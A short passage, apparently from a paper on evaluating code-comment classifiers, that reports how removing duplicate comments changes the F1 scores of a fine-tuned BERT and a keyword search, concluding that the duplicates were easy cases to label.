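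Duplicates can inflate the scores of fine-tuned models in a similar way, as they may have done for RoBERTa on GnuCash. Islam and colleagues found 15,439 duplicates among their 47,994 comments, and kept all comments from a project on the same side of the train-test split. Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 of the released BERT from 0.71 to 0.69. The F1 of the keyword search, which has no training data to memorise, fell further, from 0.75 to 0.70. The duplicates in this dataset therefore seem to have raised the scores mainly because they were easy to label.
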